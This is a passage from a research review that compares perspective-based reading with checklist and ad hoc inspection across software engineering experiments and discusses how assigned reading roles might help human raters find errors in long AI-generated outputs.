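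An earlier version of the paper, in Regnell's doctoral thesis *Requirements Engineering with Use Cases* (1999), suggests that the choice of people can matter a lot. It also included a group of nine PhD students who read the same documents with a checklist. They found 38% of the errors on average, compared with 25% for the master's students who used PBR, and nearly twice as many per hour. Regnell attributes this mainly to experience, but because each group used a different technique, the design can't separate the effect of the readers from that of the technique. The journal version leaves out the PhD students.

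A more serious possibility is that the three tasks were too similar. All of them require the reader to go through the requirements and model the system's functions. Someone writing a use case for withdrawing money and someone writing tests for withdrawals will both notice if the document doesn't state a withdrawal limit. Regnell points out that use cases can serve as a basis for test cases and suggests giving testers a procedure based on use cases, which would make the two roles even more similar.

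It is also unclear how much the tasks shaped the students' reading. The students received modeling forms for their roles, but the published analysis uses only the errors they found and their reading times. If some of them read the document in their usual way, listed the errors and filled in the forms afterwards, the roles would look the same because the students hadn't used them. Measuring whether readers followed their roles is therefore even more important when an experiment finds no difference between roles than when it finds one.

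The list of known errors could also have hidden differences between perspectives. The researchers gave no credit for real problems missing from the list, so the data would not show it if, say, users were good at noticing them. Regnell and colleagues say that only a few of the rejected reports were questionable, so this probably didn't matter much.

Other experiments suggest that reading procedures can sometimes lead people to different errors. *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) found that the errors detected by members of PBR teams overlapped less than those detected by members of checklist teams. This favors PBR over checklists, but it doesn't show that the variety of roles was responsible, because the experiment had no teams in which everyone used the same PBR role. In a related technique, defect-based reading, each reader follows a procedure aimed at a particular class of errors. According to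 a summary by Regnell and colleagues, Porter, Votta and Basili found in 1995 that these readers were better than others at finding the errors their procedures targeted and about as good at finding the rest. A replication with professionals at Lucent Technologies confirmed this, but one with students in Bari did not.

The Lund roles may have been the wrong ones, or their procedures may have given them too little support. Regnell and colleagues consider this explanation themselves, and it fits the results. Designers, testers and users all need a complete and consistent specification, so a missing limit or a contradiction matters to each of them. Roles with more distinct concerns might overlap less. A rater who tries to act on an AI-written report's advice and one who checks its claims against the cited sources have less reason to notice the same errors than a designer and a tester of the same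 cash machine. But the Lund roles also seemed different on paper, and the lists of errors they produced were still similar.

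## Replications, checklists and the pooled evidence

PBR's apparent benefit depends on what researchers compare it with. Readers who followed PBR procedures generally found more errors than readers who used their own methods. Comparisons with checklists are less consistent. PBR teams clearly did better in two experiments, one on program code and one on design diagrams, but a pooled analysis from 2009 found that checklist teams did better on requirements documents. That analysis also found strong signs of researcher bias.

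### The first replications

Regnell and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments before running their own at Lund. Five of the eight tested defect-based reading, a related technique that assigns each reader a class of errors to look for.

| Site | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 48 students | Defect-based reading with ad hoc and checklist reading | Defect-based reading better |
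| Lucent Technologies | 18 professionals | Defect-based reading with ad hoc and checklist reading | Defect-based reading better |
| Strathclyde | 50 students | Defect-based reading with checklist reading | Mixed |
| Bari | 30 students | Defect-based reading with ad hoc and checklist reading | No significant difference |
| Linköping | 24 students | Defect-based reading with checklist reading | No significant difference |
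| NASA | 26 professionals | PBR with usual reading | PBR teams better, clearly so only in the main run |
| Kaiserslautern | 51 students | PBR with ad hoc reading | PBR better |
| Trondheim | 48 students | PBR with a version that had fuller instructions | Fuller instructions took longer and did not raise detection |

All the clear successes came from groups that included an inventor of the technique. Adam Porter and Lawrence Votta, who helped invent defect-based reading, ran both the Maryland and the Lucent experiments. Oliver Laitenberger, a co-author of the original PBR paper, worked on the Kaiserslautern experiment. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, the groups at Bari and Linköping explained their results differently, saying that their students lacked experience with the subject matter and "had to learn too many new things" at once. That is plausible, although the Maryland readers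 were students too. Hayes's 1999 pooled analysis of the five defect-based experiments favored the technique overall, but the effect size was very uncertain.

Readers who follow a structured procedure can also do worse than readers who have none. Cheng and Jeffery (1996) gave some readers questions that each covered one kind of program element, such as inputs or files. The ad hoc readers, who had no set procedure, found more errors on average. Cheng and Jeffery attributed this to differences in experience between the groups.

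In Trondheim, the more detailed reading procedure took readers longer and did not help them find more defects. Adding detail may therefore not help when readers ignore a short procedure.

### Professional programmers at Bosch

The strongest evidence for PBR over checklists comes from Bosch Telecom in Germany. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, trained 60 professional programmers there in three runs of 20. Each person read two pieces of the company's own code, each 375 to 915 lines long with 8 to 16 known errors. Everyone also had a specification that the researchers treated as error-free.

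The order of the techniques varied, unlike in the NASA experiments. In each run, one group of ten used PBR on the first piece of code and a checklist on the second, and the other group began with the checklist. Practice could therefore help both techniques equally. Group membership depended on who was free on which days, so the researchers couldn't assign people at random, but they randomly chose which group started with PBR.

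The checklist had 27 questions on one page. PBR readers took one of two roles:

- The code analyst drew a diagram of which functions call which, worked out what each function does, starting with the simplest, and compared the result with the specification.
- The tester drew the same diagram, made up test cases for each function, and worked through them mentally to see whether the code would give the specified output.

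Each team paired one analyst with one tester. The same pairs also served as the teams for the checklist reading, so the researchers could compare each team with itself. The teams held real meetings, in which they found very few new errors and lost very few that members had already found. The coverage figures leave out the errors first noticed in those meetings.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
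| Extra team coverage with PBR | 13 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| One-sided p-value for coverage | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average reading time, checklist | 115 minutes | 119 minutes | 168 minutes |
| Average reading time, PBR | 146 minutes | 133 minutes | 151 minutes |
| Time saved per error found, including the meeting | 18 minutes | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |

(The coverage gains and time savings are calculated from the published effect sizes and standard deviations.)

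PBR teams found more errors in every run. In the first run, PBR readers also took half an hour longer, so extra time could explain part of the gain. It can't explain the gain in the third run, which was the largest even though PBR readers spent less time on average.

The paper overstates the statistical significance of these results. Laitenberger and colleagues combined the p-values from the three runs with Fisher's method, which compares a total with a chi-square distribution. The paper's description of the method implies six degrees of freedom for three runs, which is correct, but the published p-value of 0.000016 matches two. With six, it is about 0.001. The same correction raises the p-value for the overall cost per error from 0.00012 to 0.006. Both results are still statistically significant by the usual standards.

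PBR readers also seem to have followed the technique well. They handed in their diagrams and test cases, and the researchers checked them. When asked which technique was easiest, 34 of the 60 programmers chose the checklist, 13 their everyday method and 11 PBR, so PBR's advantage didn't depend on people finding it easy.

However, the comparison was less fair to the checklist than it looks. The planted errors were meant to be ones that compilers and similar tools can't detect, but the checklist's first question was whether the programmer had declared every variable before using it, which a compiler checks automatically. The checklist's headings covered data, computation, comparisons, control flow, interfaces and memory, but not agreement with the specification. Both PBR procedures told readers to compare the code with the specification. A checklist with the same instruction might have closed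 some of the gap without any roles.

### Low overlap doesn't mean high coverage

Laitenberger and colleagues favor PBR, but they rejected a common explanation among its supporters, that it works by reducing the overlap between readers, after testing it with a simple model. The model is like the earlier examples of specialized roles, but with two readers and half the errors suited to each role.

| | Reader whose role suits the error | Other reader | Both find it | Team finds it |
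|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| PBR with broad roles | 80% | 46% | 37% | 89% |
| PBR with narrow roles | 60% | 10% | 6% | 64% |

The team with broad roles has more overlap than the checklist team but still finds more errors. The team with narrow roles has hardly any overlap and finds fewer, so low overlap can mean that readers are missing many errors.

This weakens the argument from lower overlap in *PBR vs. checklist*. In the model, if a role cuts a reader's chance of finding errors outside it from 50% to 10%, the chance of finding errors inside it has to rise above 72% before the team does better than one with a checklist.

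### Design diagrams

In August 1999, Laitenberger and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 18 practitioners on a software development course. The practitioners inspected two designs in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software. The design for a web-based quiz had 21 planted errors, and the one for a shop's sales system had 19. Each PBR team had a designer, a tester and an implementer. The implementer checked whether the design contained everything a programmer would need. The researchers assigned people to groups and roles at random, and half of them used PBR first.

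| | Checklist | PBR |
|---|---|---|
| Average team coverage | 43% | 58% |
| Reading time per error found | 85 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Meeting time per error found | 47 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Total time per error found | 132 minutes | 56 minutes |

These times are totals for the whole team. Multiplying the averages suggests that PBR teams, which found more defects, also spent about a third less time reading. Laitenberger and colleagues had expected PBR to take at least as long, because its readers have to make things. It may have taken less time because each checklist reader had to check all the diagrams for everything, while a PBR reader could concentrate on the information relevant to one role.

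Much of the saving came from meetings. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that people who understand a document better need less time to explain the errors they found and dismiss false alarms. At Bosch, too, meetings took less time per error after PBR, and more readers reported a good understanding of the code. Shorter meetings would matter a great deal in evaluating AI outputs if experts have to settle disputed errors.

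However, the experiment had only six teams. Swapping the PBR and checklist scores within teams gives 64 possible arrangements, so a permutation test can't produce a p-value below 1/64, or 0.016. The p-value for coverage was 0.031, the next lowest possible value. The published figures also leave out two people whose performance differed greatly from everyone else's, though the researchers say including them wouldn't have changed the conclusions.

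The checklist may again have been a weak comparison. Laitenberger and colleagues couldn't find an existing one for this kind of design, so they wrote their own. They piloted and improved both the checklist and the PBR procedures before the experiment, but neither had a history of use in a company, whereas NASA's reading method had developed over several years. In a later experiment on UML designs with teams of three, PBR and checklists were about equally effective, both when people read alone and when they met.

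### What the pooled analysis found

Marcus Ciolkowski had worked on the Kaiserslautern replication, which favored PBR. In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (2009), however, he combined the available experiments on team coverage and found no clear positive effect. On requirements documents, PBR teams did better than ad hoc teams but worse than checklist teams. He also found "strong indicators of researcher bias".

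The finding about checklists doesn't contradict the Bosch and UML results, because those experiments used code and design diagrams. Code readers at Bosch could compare the program with a correct specification, and UML readers could compare the designs with analysis documents. Readers of a requirements document often have nothing to check it against, so they must look for gaps and contradictions within it. PBR may help more when there is a second document to compare. If so, the Bosch results are the better guide for a rater who checks an AI-written report against its sources, and the requirements results for one who has only the report. No experiment seems to have tested this explanation, and differences in the checklists or the researchers could explain the pattern just as well.

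Researchers can bias a study without being dishonest. People who have spent years on a technique tend to write better instructions for it than for its rival, and may teach it with more enthusiasm. They also make judgment calls. At Bosch, when a reader reported a problem that wasn't on the list of known errors, Laitenberger and colleagues decided whether it was real. Having a second group of researchers write the checklist, and using graders who didn't know which technique a reader had used, would have removed much of the opportunity for bias. The NASA experiments did have such graders.

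Still, the case for PBR is better than "no clear positive effect" might suggest. At Bosch, experienced professionals inspected the company's own code with no time limit, and the techniques were tested in both orders. Between them, the PBR teams found every known error in three of the six pieces of code and all but one in each of the others. An average over very different experiments can hide conditions in which a technique works well, and Ciolkowski points out that differences between studies make software engineering experiments hard to pool. His result makes it hard to recommend PBR for every document but leaves open whether it is worth using for some.

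### Two effect sizes from the same data

To pool experiments with different documents and scores, researchers convert each result into an effect size. This is usually the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. In a crossover design, like that of the Bosch experiment, everyone uses both techniques, half in each order. Madeyski and Kitchenham (2017), in *Effect sizes and their variance for AB/BA crossover design studies*, explain that the effect size is then ambiguous because there are two standard deviations to choose from.

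One measures how much people differ from each other when they use the same technique. The other leaves out lasting differences between people and measures only how much each person's own scores vary. The second is smaller if people who do well with one technique also tend to do well with the other, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger effect size. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores with the two techniques, then:

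effect size based on differences between people = effect size based on variation within people × √(1 − *r*)

At Bosch the unit was the team, but the same formula applies. In the first run the correlation was 0.77, so √(1 − *r*) is 0.48, and the two effect sizes differ by a factor of about two.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a team's two scores | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.03 | |
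| Effect size, variation within teams | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Effect size, differences between teams | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Laitenberger and colleagues used the first of these effect sizes and described its average of 1.08 as large. The average on the other measure is 0.68, which falls between medium (0.5) and large (0.8) on the same conventional scale. The two measures also rank the runs differently, with the first run ahead on one and the third on the other, although both are based on the same errors found by the teams.

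Both numbers are valid. Madeyski and Kitchenham recommend the within-person version for estimating how much an individual is likely to improve, and the other for comparing techniques across experiments. An experiment that gives each technique to a separate group can produce only the second kind. Pooling such an experiment with the 1.46 from Bosch would make the Bosch effect look twice as large merely because of its design. Each design also needs its own formula for the effect size's precision, because more precise results usually get more weight in the pool.

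Madeyski and Kitchenham later corrected and re-analyzed Ciolkowski's data. Their published data set, *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, has 21 rows and records whether each study used a crossover design, along with both Ciolkowski's effect size and the one originally reported. Choosing a different standard deviation can't reverse the result of a single experiment, but it can change how much that experiment contributes to the average. Kitchenham and Madeyski (2024) also warn, in *Recommendations for analysing and meta-analysing small sample size software engineering experiments*, that small samples can make ordinary effect sizes unreliable. For example, leaving out one team at Bosch shrinks the third run's effect on reading time per error from 0.30 to 0.06.

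Crossover designs are also open to the carry-over that worried the NASA researchers, and no formula can correct for it. Laitenberger and colleagues tested for carry-over in both experiments and found none, but such tests have little power, and each run had at most ten teams. Madeyski and Kitchenham therefore advise researchers who expect carry-over to choose another design. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) found that researchers modeled carry-over in only about 3% of the cases it reviewed.

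### The role or the work?

Denger, Ciolkowski, Lanubile and colleagues call the active work in PBR "active guidance" and have studied it separately from the role. If the benefit comes from making something rather than from the role, an organization could give every rater the same exercise instead of developing and teaching three procedures.

The Bosch and UML experiments can't separate the effect of having a role from the effect of active work, because the checklist readers had no role and weren't asked to produce anything. At Lund, where every reader did active work, mixing the roles hardly helped. Together with the success of perspective-based reading against ad hoc reading, this suggests that active work accounts for much of the benefit.

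Ciolkowski's result doesn't fit that explanation well, though. Checklist readers usually don't produce anything as they read, yet on requirements documents their teams did better than PBR teams. A good list of questions may sometimes help more than an exercise, or the exercise may take time that readers could have spent looking for errors. The longer reading times in Trondheim fit the second possibility.

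A direct test would give all checklist readers the same questions and the same amount of time, but only some of them an exercise. If the exercise raised detection, the next test would be whether giving each reader a different exercise raised team coverage further.

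## Assigned viewpoints on other kinds of material

Outside requirements and design inspection, telling people what to look for has often helped them find it. One instruction to think about security made developers much more likely to notice security flaws in code, and people who read a story as a burglar remembered details that a burglar would want. These gains come mainly from focusing on a particular kind of information. There is much less evidence that teams benefit from their members' different viewpoints, and most of it comes from one experiment on web forms.

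### A focus without a role

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code online. The code had two planted flaws. When a database query failed, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. Some developers got no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Some of this second group also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a shorter one tailored to this code. Both checklists had questions that pointed to the two flaws.

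| | Developers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security focus | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Security focus and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Security focus and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The published table gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that the focus made developers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The average detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, although groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest one. Many of the developers who missed the MD5 flaw said they didn't know enough, and one had thought that MD5 "was a good choice".

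The researchers scored people individually and gave no one a role, so the gain came entirely from attention. For these two flaws, the best team would have everybody look for security problems. A team of three developers working independently without instructions would find the logging flaw about 9% of the time. Giving one member the security focus would raise this to 50%, and giving it to all three would raise it to 85%. Dividing up the work makes sense only if people who concentrate on security miss other errors. Braz and colleagues couldn't measure whether they do, because they had tried to remove every other problem from the code.

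A design inspection in 2001 did show such a drawback. In *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin had 23 students look for 38 faults in the design of a taxi management system. Eleven students worked through descriptions of how people would use the system, starting with the most important uses, and the other twelve used a checklist. The first group found 75% more of the faults that mattered most to users, but the checklist group found 63% more of the faults that mattered least.

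### An attacker's role against a targeted guide

In the last of three experiments on security requirements, Villamizar and colleagues compared a full attacker procedure with a more direct guide. Twenty-three undergraduates looked for 14 planted defects in two short descriptions of what a user wants from a program and in the accompanying security rules.

One group used a guide that software had tailored to each description. For a customer who wants to export personal information, for example, the guide listed five confidentiality requirements from OWASP, an online community that publishes web security standards. Readers checked whether the rules left out any of these requirements, and whether any rule was ambiguous, contradictory or wrong. The other group had the full list of OWASP requirements and used a "black hat" version of PBR, which adds an attacker to the usual roles of designer and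 tester. A reader in the attacker role invents ways to exploit the system and answers questions about encryption, user identity and invalid data.

Readers with the guide found 58% of the defects on average, compared with 38% for the black hat group. They also reported fewer false alarms, 1.7 per person against 5.4. The individual results show where the difference came from:

| Type of defect | Number planted | Targeted guide | Black hat PBR |
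|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | 4 | 75% | 32% |
| Contradiction | 4 | 64% | 57% |
| Ambiguity | 4 | 41% | 30% |
| Incorrect fact | 2 | 50% | 32% |

(These figures leave out one student who found a single defect with the guide. Including that student would lower the guide's overall average to 54%.)

Missing requirements account for about 60% of the gap, which is unsurprising because the guide told readers which requirements should be there. Villamizar and colleagues acknowledge that the black hat procedure didn't cover all the types of defect they had planted, so the comparison favored their guide. Still, a rater who has to imagine attacks can easily overlook a missing safeguard that a short list would have revealed.

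It is unclear whether the black hat procedure helped. Undergraduates in the first experiment who had only the OWASP list found 23% of the defects, but the researchers later added training and simplified the reporting form. According to the individual results, undergraduates with the guide improved from 40% in the first experiment to 58% in the third, though the paper gives 54% rather than 40% for the first. An improvement of that size could explain the whole difference between the black hat group and the earlier students who had only the list.

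### Three perspectives on a web form

The closest counterpart to PBR comes from research on usability, meaning how easily people can use a program. In 1999, Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman, in *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*, asked 24 professionals at a government organization to inspect two versions of a web form. Twelve of them used nine general principles, such as consistency and clear error messages. The other twelve followed one of three procedures, with four people in each role:

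- Novice use: could someone new to the form find the right action, carry it out and understand the result?
- Expert use: does the form offer shortcuts and default values, and avoid unnecessary movements?
- Error handling: what mistakes could a user make at each step, and does the form prevent them or help the user recover?

The researchers pooled everything that the inspectors, pilot participants and two outside experts reported, then removed duplicates and false alarms. This left 82 problems in the HTML version and 61 in the Java version, none of them planted. The percentages below are shares of these problems, so the true detection rates may be lower because everyone may have missed some problems.

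| | HTML form, principles | HTML form, perspectives | Java form, principles | Java form, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 8.4% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| Average team of three | 21.8% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 32.8% |
| Team result divided by individual result | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Teams with one person in each role found 27% more problems in the HTML form and 36% more in the Java form. A permutation test that treated all 12 perspective readers as one team gave p-values of 0.097 for the HTML form and 0.045 for the Java form, both below the 0.10 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used.

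Two of the three roles directed attention as intended. People in the error-handling role found 34% of the error-handling problems in the HTML form, while people who used the principles found 14%. The novice role also more than doubled detection of the problems it targeted. The expert role made no significant difference, possibly because the inspectors were experts themselves and noticed such problems anyway.

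But the teams' gain seems to come from individuals finding more, as in the NASA experiments. Pooling three people's lists helped about as much with the principles as with the perspectives (last row of the table). The perspectives also had little overlap to reduce, because teams with the general principles already found 2.6 times as many problems as one person, and three people who never report the same problem find three times as many. Roles might matter more when each reader finds a larger share of the errors, because readers then duplicate more of each other's work.

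The perspective readers also had step-by-step procedures, while the others had only principles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a focus from the effect of having a procedure. Many readers may not have followed the procedures closely. Most people read their instructions at the start, but almost nobody looked at them again for the second form. Some perspective readers said they hadn't followed the technique well, in one case because "it would take too long".

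### What a label changes by itself

Two psychological experiments gave people a role but no procedure. For *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) wrote a story about two boys who skip school and explore one boy's house. It mentions valuable paintings and an unlocked side door, which would interest a burglar, and a leaking roof and new plumbing, which would interest a home buyer. Students who rated the details from these two viewpoints barely agreed on which were important (correlation 0.15).

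Other students read the story for two minutes, spent 12 minutes on a vocabulary test and then wrote down everything they remembered. Among those who read as burglars, more people recalled the details that mattered to a burglar (a correlation of 0.57), and a detail's importance to a home buyer made no difference. Among those who read as home buyers, the correlation between recall and importance to a home buyer was only 0.16. Students in this group were less likely to keep their role in mind while reading, perhaps because few of them had thought about buying a house.

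Goetz, Schallert and colleagues (1982), in *Reading in Perspective*, repeated the experiment with police officers, real estate students and education students. They assigned each person the burglar role, the home-buyer role or no role, and measured recall of ten details important to each role.

| Assigned role | Burglar details recalled | Home-buyer details recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 49% | 31% |
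| Home buyer | 31% | 35% |
| None | 37% | 30% |

The roles changed what people remembered but did not significantly change how much they remembered overall. People also tended to spend longer on sentences relevant to their role, which suggests the role directed their attention. However, recalling a text is different from finding errors in it. Goetz and colleagues point out that a role can also affect what people later retrieve from memory, but a rater can look at the document again.

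Roles that clearly change what readers notice may still add little to what a team finds. Suppose that recalling a detail were like finding an error and that readers worked independently. A pair with one reader in the burglar role and one in the home-buyer role would find 60.1% of the details. Two burglars would find 63.1% and two home buyers 55.3%, for an average of 59.2%. Mixing the roles therefore adds less than one percentage point. The burglar role raised recall of burglar details by 18 percentage points compared with the home-buyer role, but both groups recalled similar shares of the home-buyer details, so mixing the roles adds almost nothing to the share of those details a pair finds.

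### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a group's view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether this works as well as sincere disagreement. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant preferred a low award and learned that two others did too. A third either agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one as an assigned devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance.

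Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to lead them to think of more support for the view they already held. In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth and others varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion and measured the quantity and quality of the solutions they proposed. Ozan Varol (2018) summarizes the research as showing that only sincere dissent improved the solutions. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that it is hard to argue with someone who is pretending.

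These experiments measured how people respond to dissent, not how many problems the dissenter finds. They therefore matter little for raters who read alone and pool their lists, but more for raters who meet to decide which reported errors are real. In a meeting, colleagues may dismiss an objection from someone who is "just being the adversary". A rater can reduce this risk by citing evidence others can check, such as the passage in a cited source that contradicts an AI-written report.

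### Playing a role without the stake

A hired rater usually doesn't stand to gain from an error, as an adversary does, or to be harmed by one, as an end user may be, but people don't seem to need such a stake to notice different things. In the experiment by Goetz and colleagues, the assigned role affected recall much more clearly than the reader's occupation did. Police officers spent slightly longer on the burglar details than on the home-buyer details, but their recall didn't favor the burglar details significantly more than the other groups' recall did. This was a weak test of expertise, since the real estate students were taking an introductory course. The experiment also can't show how much more an actual burglar would have noticed, because no one in it had a real stake.

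A rater with no stake in the role may give it up sooner than someone who has one. A real attacker has a reason to try a fifth approach after four have failed, but a rater paid by the hour may stop once the form is filled in. The students who read as home buyers had to keep their role in mind for only two minutes, and some still didn't, and long AI outputs make this problem worse. Comparing what raters did in the first and second hours would show whether they were still following the role.

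People with a stake in an output also know which errors are serious. Someone about to follow a report's medical or financial advice knows which mistakes would harm them, while a rater pretending to be that person has to guess. The ranked uses in the experiment by Thelin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Real users could rank what they need from an AI output, and raters could then check it in that order. An adversary's knowledge is harder to supply. A rater who has never heard that MD5 is unsafe won't learn it from being told to think like an attacker.

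## Studies of people judging AI output that come closest

A search turned up no study that randomly assigned raters different reading roles and counted the errors they found in long AI outputs. Several studies recruit people who already hold different roles, such as dietitians and their clients. Others ask raters to judge on someone else's behalf but don't ask them to look for errors.

A study that answered the question would meet five conditions:

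1. People, not AI models, judge the AI output.
2. The experimenter assigns roles at random, so that the people in each role are alike on average.
3. The outputs are long. One careful reader may be able to check a short answer from every angle.
4. The errors are known in advance.
5. A comparison group does the same amount of reading without distinct roles.

The inspection experiments came closer to testing assigned reading roles with requirements documents than any study seems to have come with AI output. NASA's 1995 run fell short mainly because participants always used their usual reading method first.

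### Dietitians, teachers and the people they help

Szymanski and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users who had seen a dietitian or had help with math. Everyone wrote criteria for judging AI answers to three requests, such as advice for a person with Crohn's disease. They spent about 10 minutes on each request before seeing any answers, then about 15 minutes reading three AI answers and adding or revising criteria.

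The experts clearly drew on their training. One dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting in weight-loss advice, then added paleo diets and carb cycling after an AI answer recommended them. But the counts don't divide neatly into experts who care about facts and lay users who care about presentation. These are the average numbers of nutrition criteria per person:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before reading | Dietitians, after reading | Lay users, before reading | Lay users, after reading |
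|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Before reading, only the lay users wrote criteria about formatting or clarity. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote about as many as the lay users on formatting and more than twice as many on clarity. The lay users never mentioned the safety of diets. With five people in each group, one person who wrote many criteria could change these averages. Still, they suggest that reading the same text can remove differences in what people care about but not differences in what they know.

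The study meets only the first condition. The participants' backgrounds determined their roles, the answers were short, and nobody had a list of the answers' errors. There was no comparison group without a distinct role.

Chiang and colleagues watched four teaching experts agree on shared criteria for 26 short AI answers. The experts first wrote criteria alone for ten minutes, then pooled their lists, settled on a common vocabulary and removed duplicates. This is a sensible way to write one rubric, but it works against complementarity because everyone ends up checking for the same things. All four also had the same kind of expertise.

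### Recruiting someone or assigning a role

A dietitian and a client differ in training, habits, vocabulary and what they have at stake. If they find different errors, any of these differences could be the reason. That result would support hiring both, but it wouldn't show that a company could get the same benefit by telling one of two similar raters to read as a dietitian.

Randomly assigning roles to raters tests the effect of the instruction, since the raters don't otherwise differ on average. That makes it more useful to a company that already has raters and wants to know how to brief them. However, assigning raters a role doesn't give them knowledge they lack, such as knowledge of MD5 or dangerous diets.

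### Scientists who judged reviews of papers

In the most thorough study of experts checking detailed AI output, the experts had no assigned roles. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI models. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. This took 469 hours, or more than four hours each time a scientist worked through a paper's reviews.

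The papers averaged 8,820 words, but the AI output was a review with at most five criticisms. Kim and colleagues matched the scientists to papers by subfield and gave them all the same questions. They had no independent list of the papers' faults, so they relied on the scientists to judge whether each criticism was correct. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 86% of the time. That is good agreement for difficult material, but an experiment that relied on such judgments would misclassify some errors and false alarms.

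The study also shows little overlap between human reviewers without assigned roles. On average, a second reviewer raised only 26% of the first reviewer's criticisms, although the two commented on the same part of the reviewed paper more often (44%). The study reports another overlap figure of about 3%, but that is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms that match. Two reviews with nine criticisms each make 81 pairs, so 3% is two or three matches.

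As with the web forms, assigning roles would therefore remove little duplication. But journal editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise, and reviewers don't write down everything they notice. Three raters with similar backgrounds might overlap much more.

### Doctors, lay people and patient actors

For years, medical researchers have had clinicians and lay people rate AI answers separately. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), clinicians found signs of bias in 0.8% of answers from the AI model Med-PaLM and in 1.4% of answers written by other clinicians. Lay users found 80% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91% of the clinicians'. The model was rated better than clinicians by one group and worse by the other, but the groups had rated different qualities. Physicians and lay people also rated the next version of Med-PaLM separately in *Towards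 Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023).

In later studies, people judged whole consultations instead of single answers. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) introduced AMIE, a system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. Patient actors rated it above primary care doctors on 24 of 26 scales, and specialist physicians did so on 28 of 32.

Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested a version of AMIE that talks with patients by video. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios and rated the consultations, and 20 doctors assessed them separately. The doctors rated AMIE at least as highly as human physicians on taking a history, diagnosis and treatment. The actors preferred the way AMIE explained their conditions, but thought the human physicians were better at building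 rapport.

These actors resemble raters who read as the end user, because they judged the AI on behalf of a patient they were only playing. But profession determined who was an actor and who was a medical judge. The actors had also taken part in the conversation, and the two groups used different rating forms. Any of these differences could explain why their ratings differed. The scenarios came with correct diagnoses and a 20-point scoring guide, which together are closer to a list of known errors than what most of these studies have.

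*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used real patients instead of actors. Both the patients and the clinicians gave mostly favorable ratings. The clinicians gave borderline ratings in at most three of 98 cases on any scale, so it is hard to tell from the ratings whether the two groups notice different faults.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the same 90 short answers to medical questions from an online forum. None of the raters had taken part in a conversation, but the two groups still used different rating forms. Physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding.

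*Human vs. artificial intelligence* avoids that problem. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert all looked for factual errors in the same 70 chatbot answers about medication:

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged as containing wrong facts |
|---|---|
| Beginner | 32 (46%) |
| Advanced | 23 (33%) |
| Expert | 39 (56%) |

The beginner flagged more answers than the advanced evaluator did. Without a list of the real errors, we can't tell whether the beginner was more observant or raised more false alarms. The totals also don't show how many different answers the three evaluators flagged between them. That number could be anywhere from 39, if the expert flagged everything the others did, to all 70, if they overlapped as little as possible.

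### Helpers and attackers

AI developers have given crowdworkers tasks that resemble the end-user and adversary roles. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers on one task asked a model for help or advice and chose the more helpful of its responses. The other task was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one.

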